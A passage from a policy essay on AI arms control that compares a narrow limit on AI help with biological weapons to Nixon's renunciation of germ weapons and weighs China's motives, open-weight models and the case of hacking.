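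American sceptics doubt China's motives for supporting arms control on AI. Dodge and Hochberg think it does so partly because it is behind, and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. James Lewis recalls in a CEPA article that in conventional arms talks China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The suspicion is reasonable, but China's interest in limits does not make them bad for the United States. The United States lost little by joining the BWC, even though the Soviet Union signed it in bad faith.

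### Giving up one dangerous skill

Nixon renounced one class of weapon but kept microbiology research. The closest equivalent in AI would be to stop models from helping to design biological weapons and keep everything else.

Writing after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria, Lewis considers two ways governments could limit AI. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia could pledge not to use it in research on advanced biological weapons, or negotiators could agree on specific levels of performance that AI systems may not exceed. He thinks the pledge is unlikely for now because the leaders are occupied with other matters, and that performance limits are premature.

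The narrow limit would still sacrifice less than a general one. A state that has kept its promise to give up biological weapons has no use for an AI model that designs them. Companies would lose few legitimate customers, although models would refuse some biologists' questions about vaccines or dangerous microbes because the questions looked suspicious. A limit on general ability would be a continuing loss for hospitals, software companies and armed forces.

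A narrow promise is also easier to declare. "No help with biological weapons" is nearly as simple as the "no gas" rule that Schelling admired, and the BWC already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI. The promise does not require a pause in AI development either. Lewis thinks China is worried about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the danger without a pause, which is compatible with a narrow promise but not with a general slowdown.

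When a closed model refuses to help, someone with bad intentions can wait some months for an open-weight model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. Refusals by American companies would therefore only delay access unless Chinese developers also kept the dangerous skill out of the models they publish.

A filter is also a weaker measure than Nixon's order. The Army destroyed its agents and converted the plant at Pine Bluff to other work. A company that trains its model to refuse certain questions usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, where a thief or a careless employee could reach it. Leaving that knowledge out during training would be closer to what Nixon ordered, but medicine also needs much of it.

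Whether this restraint matters depends on how much AI adds to what a weapons team can already do. If Lewis is right that germs would remain hard to use as weapons, the restraint would prevent less harm than its supporters hope, but it would also require giving up very little, as Nixon's decision did.

Hacking is much less suited to the same treatment, because repairing software takes the same skill as attacking it. Nerve gas was in roughly the same position in 1969, when its owners found it too useful to give up. The companies that signed the White House accord promised only to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
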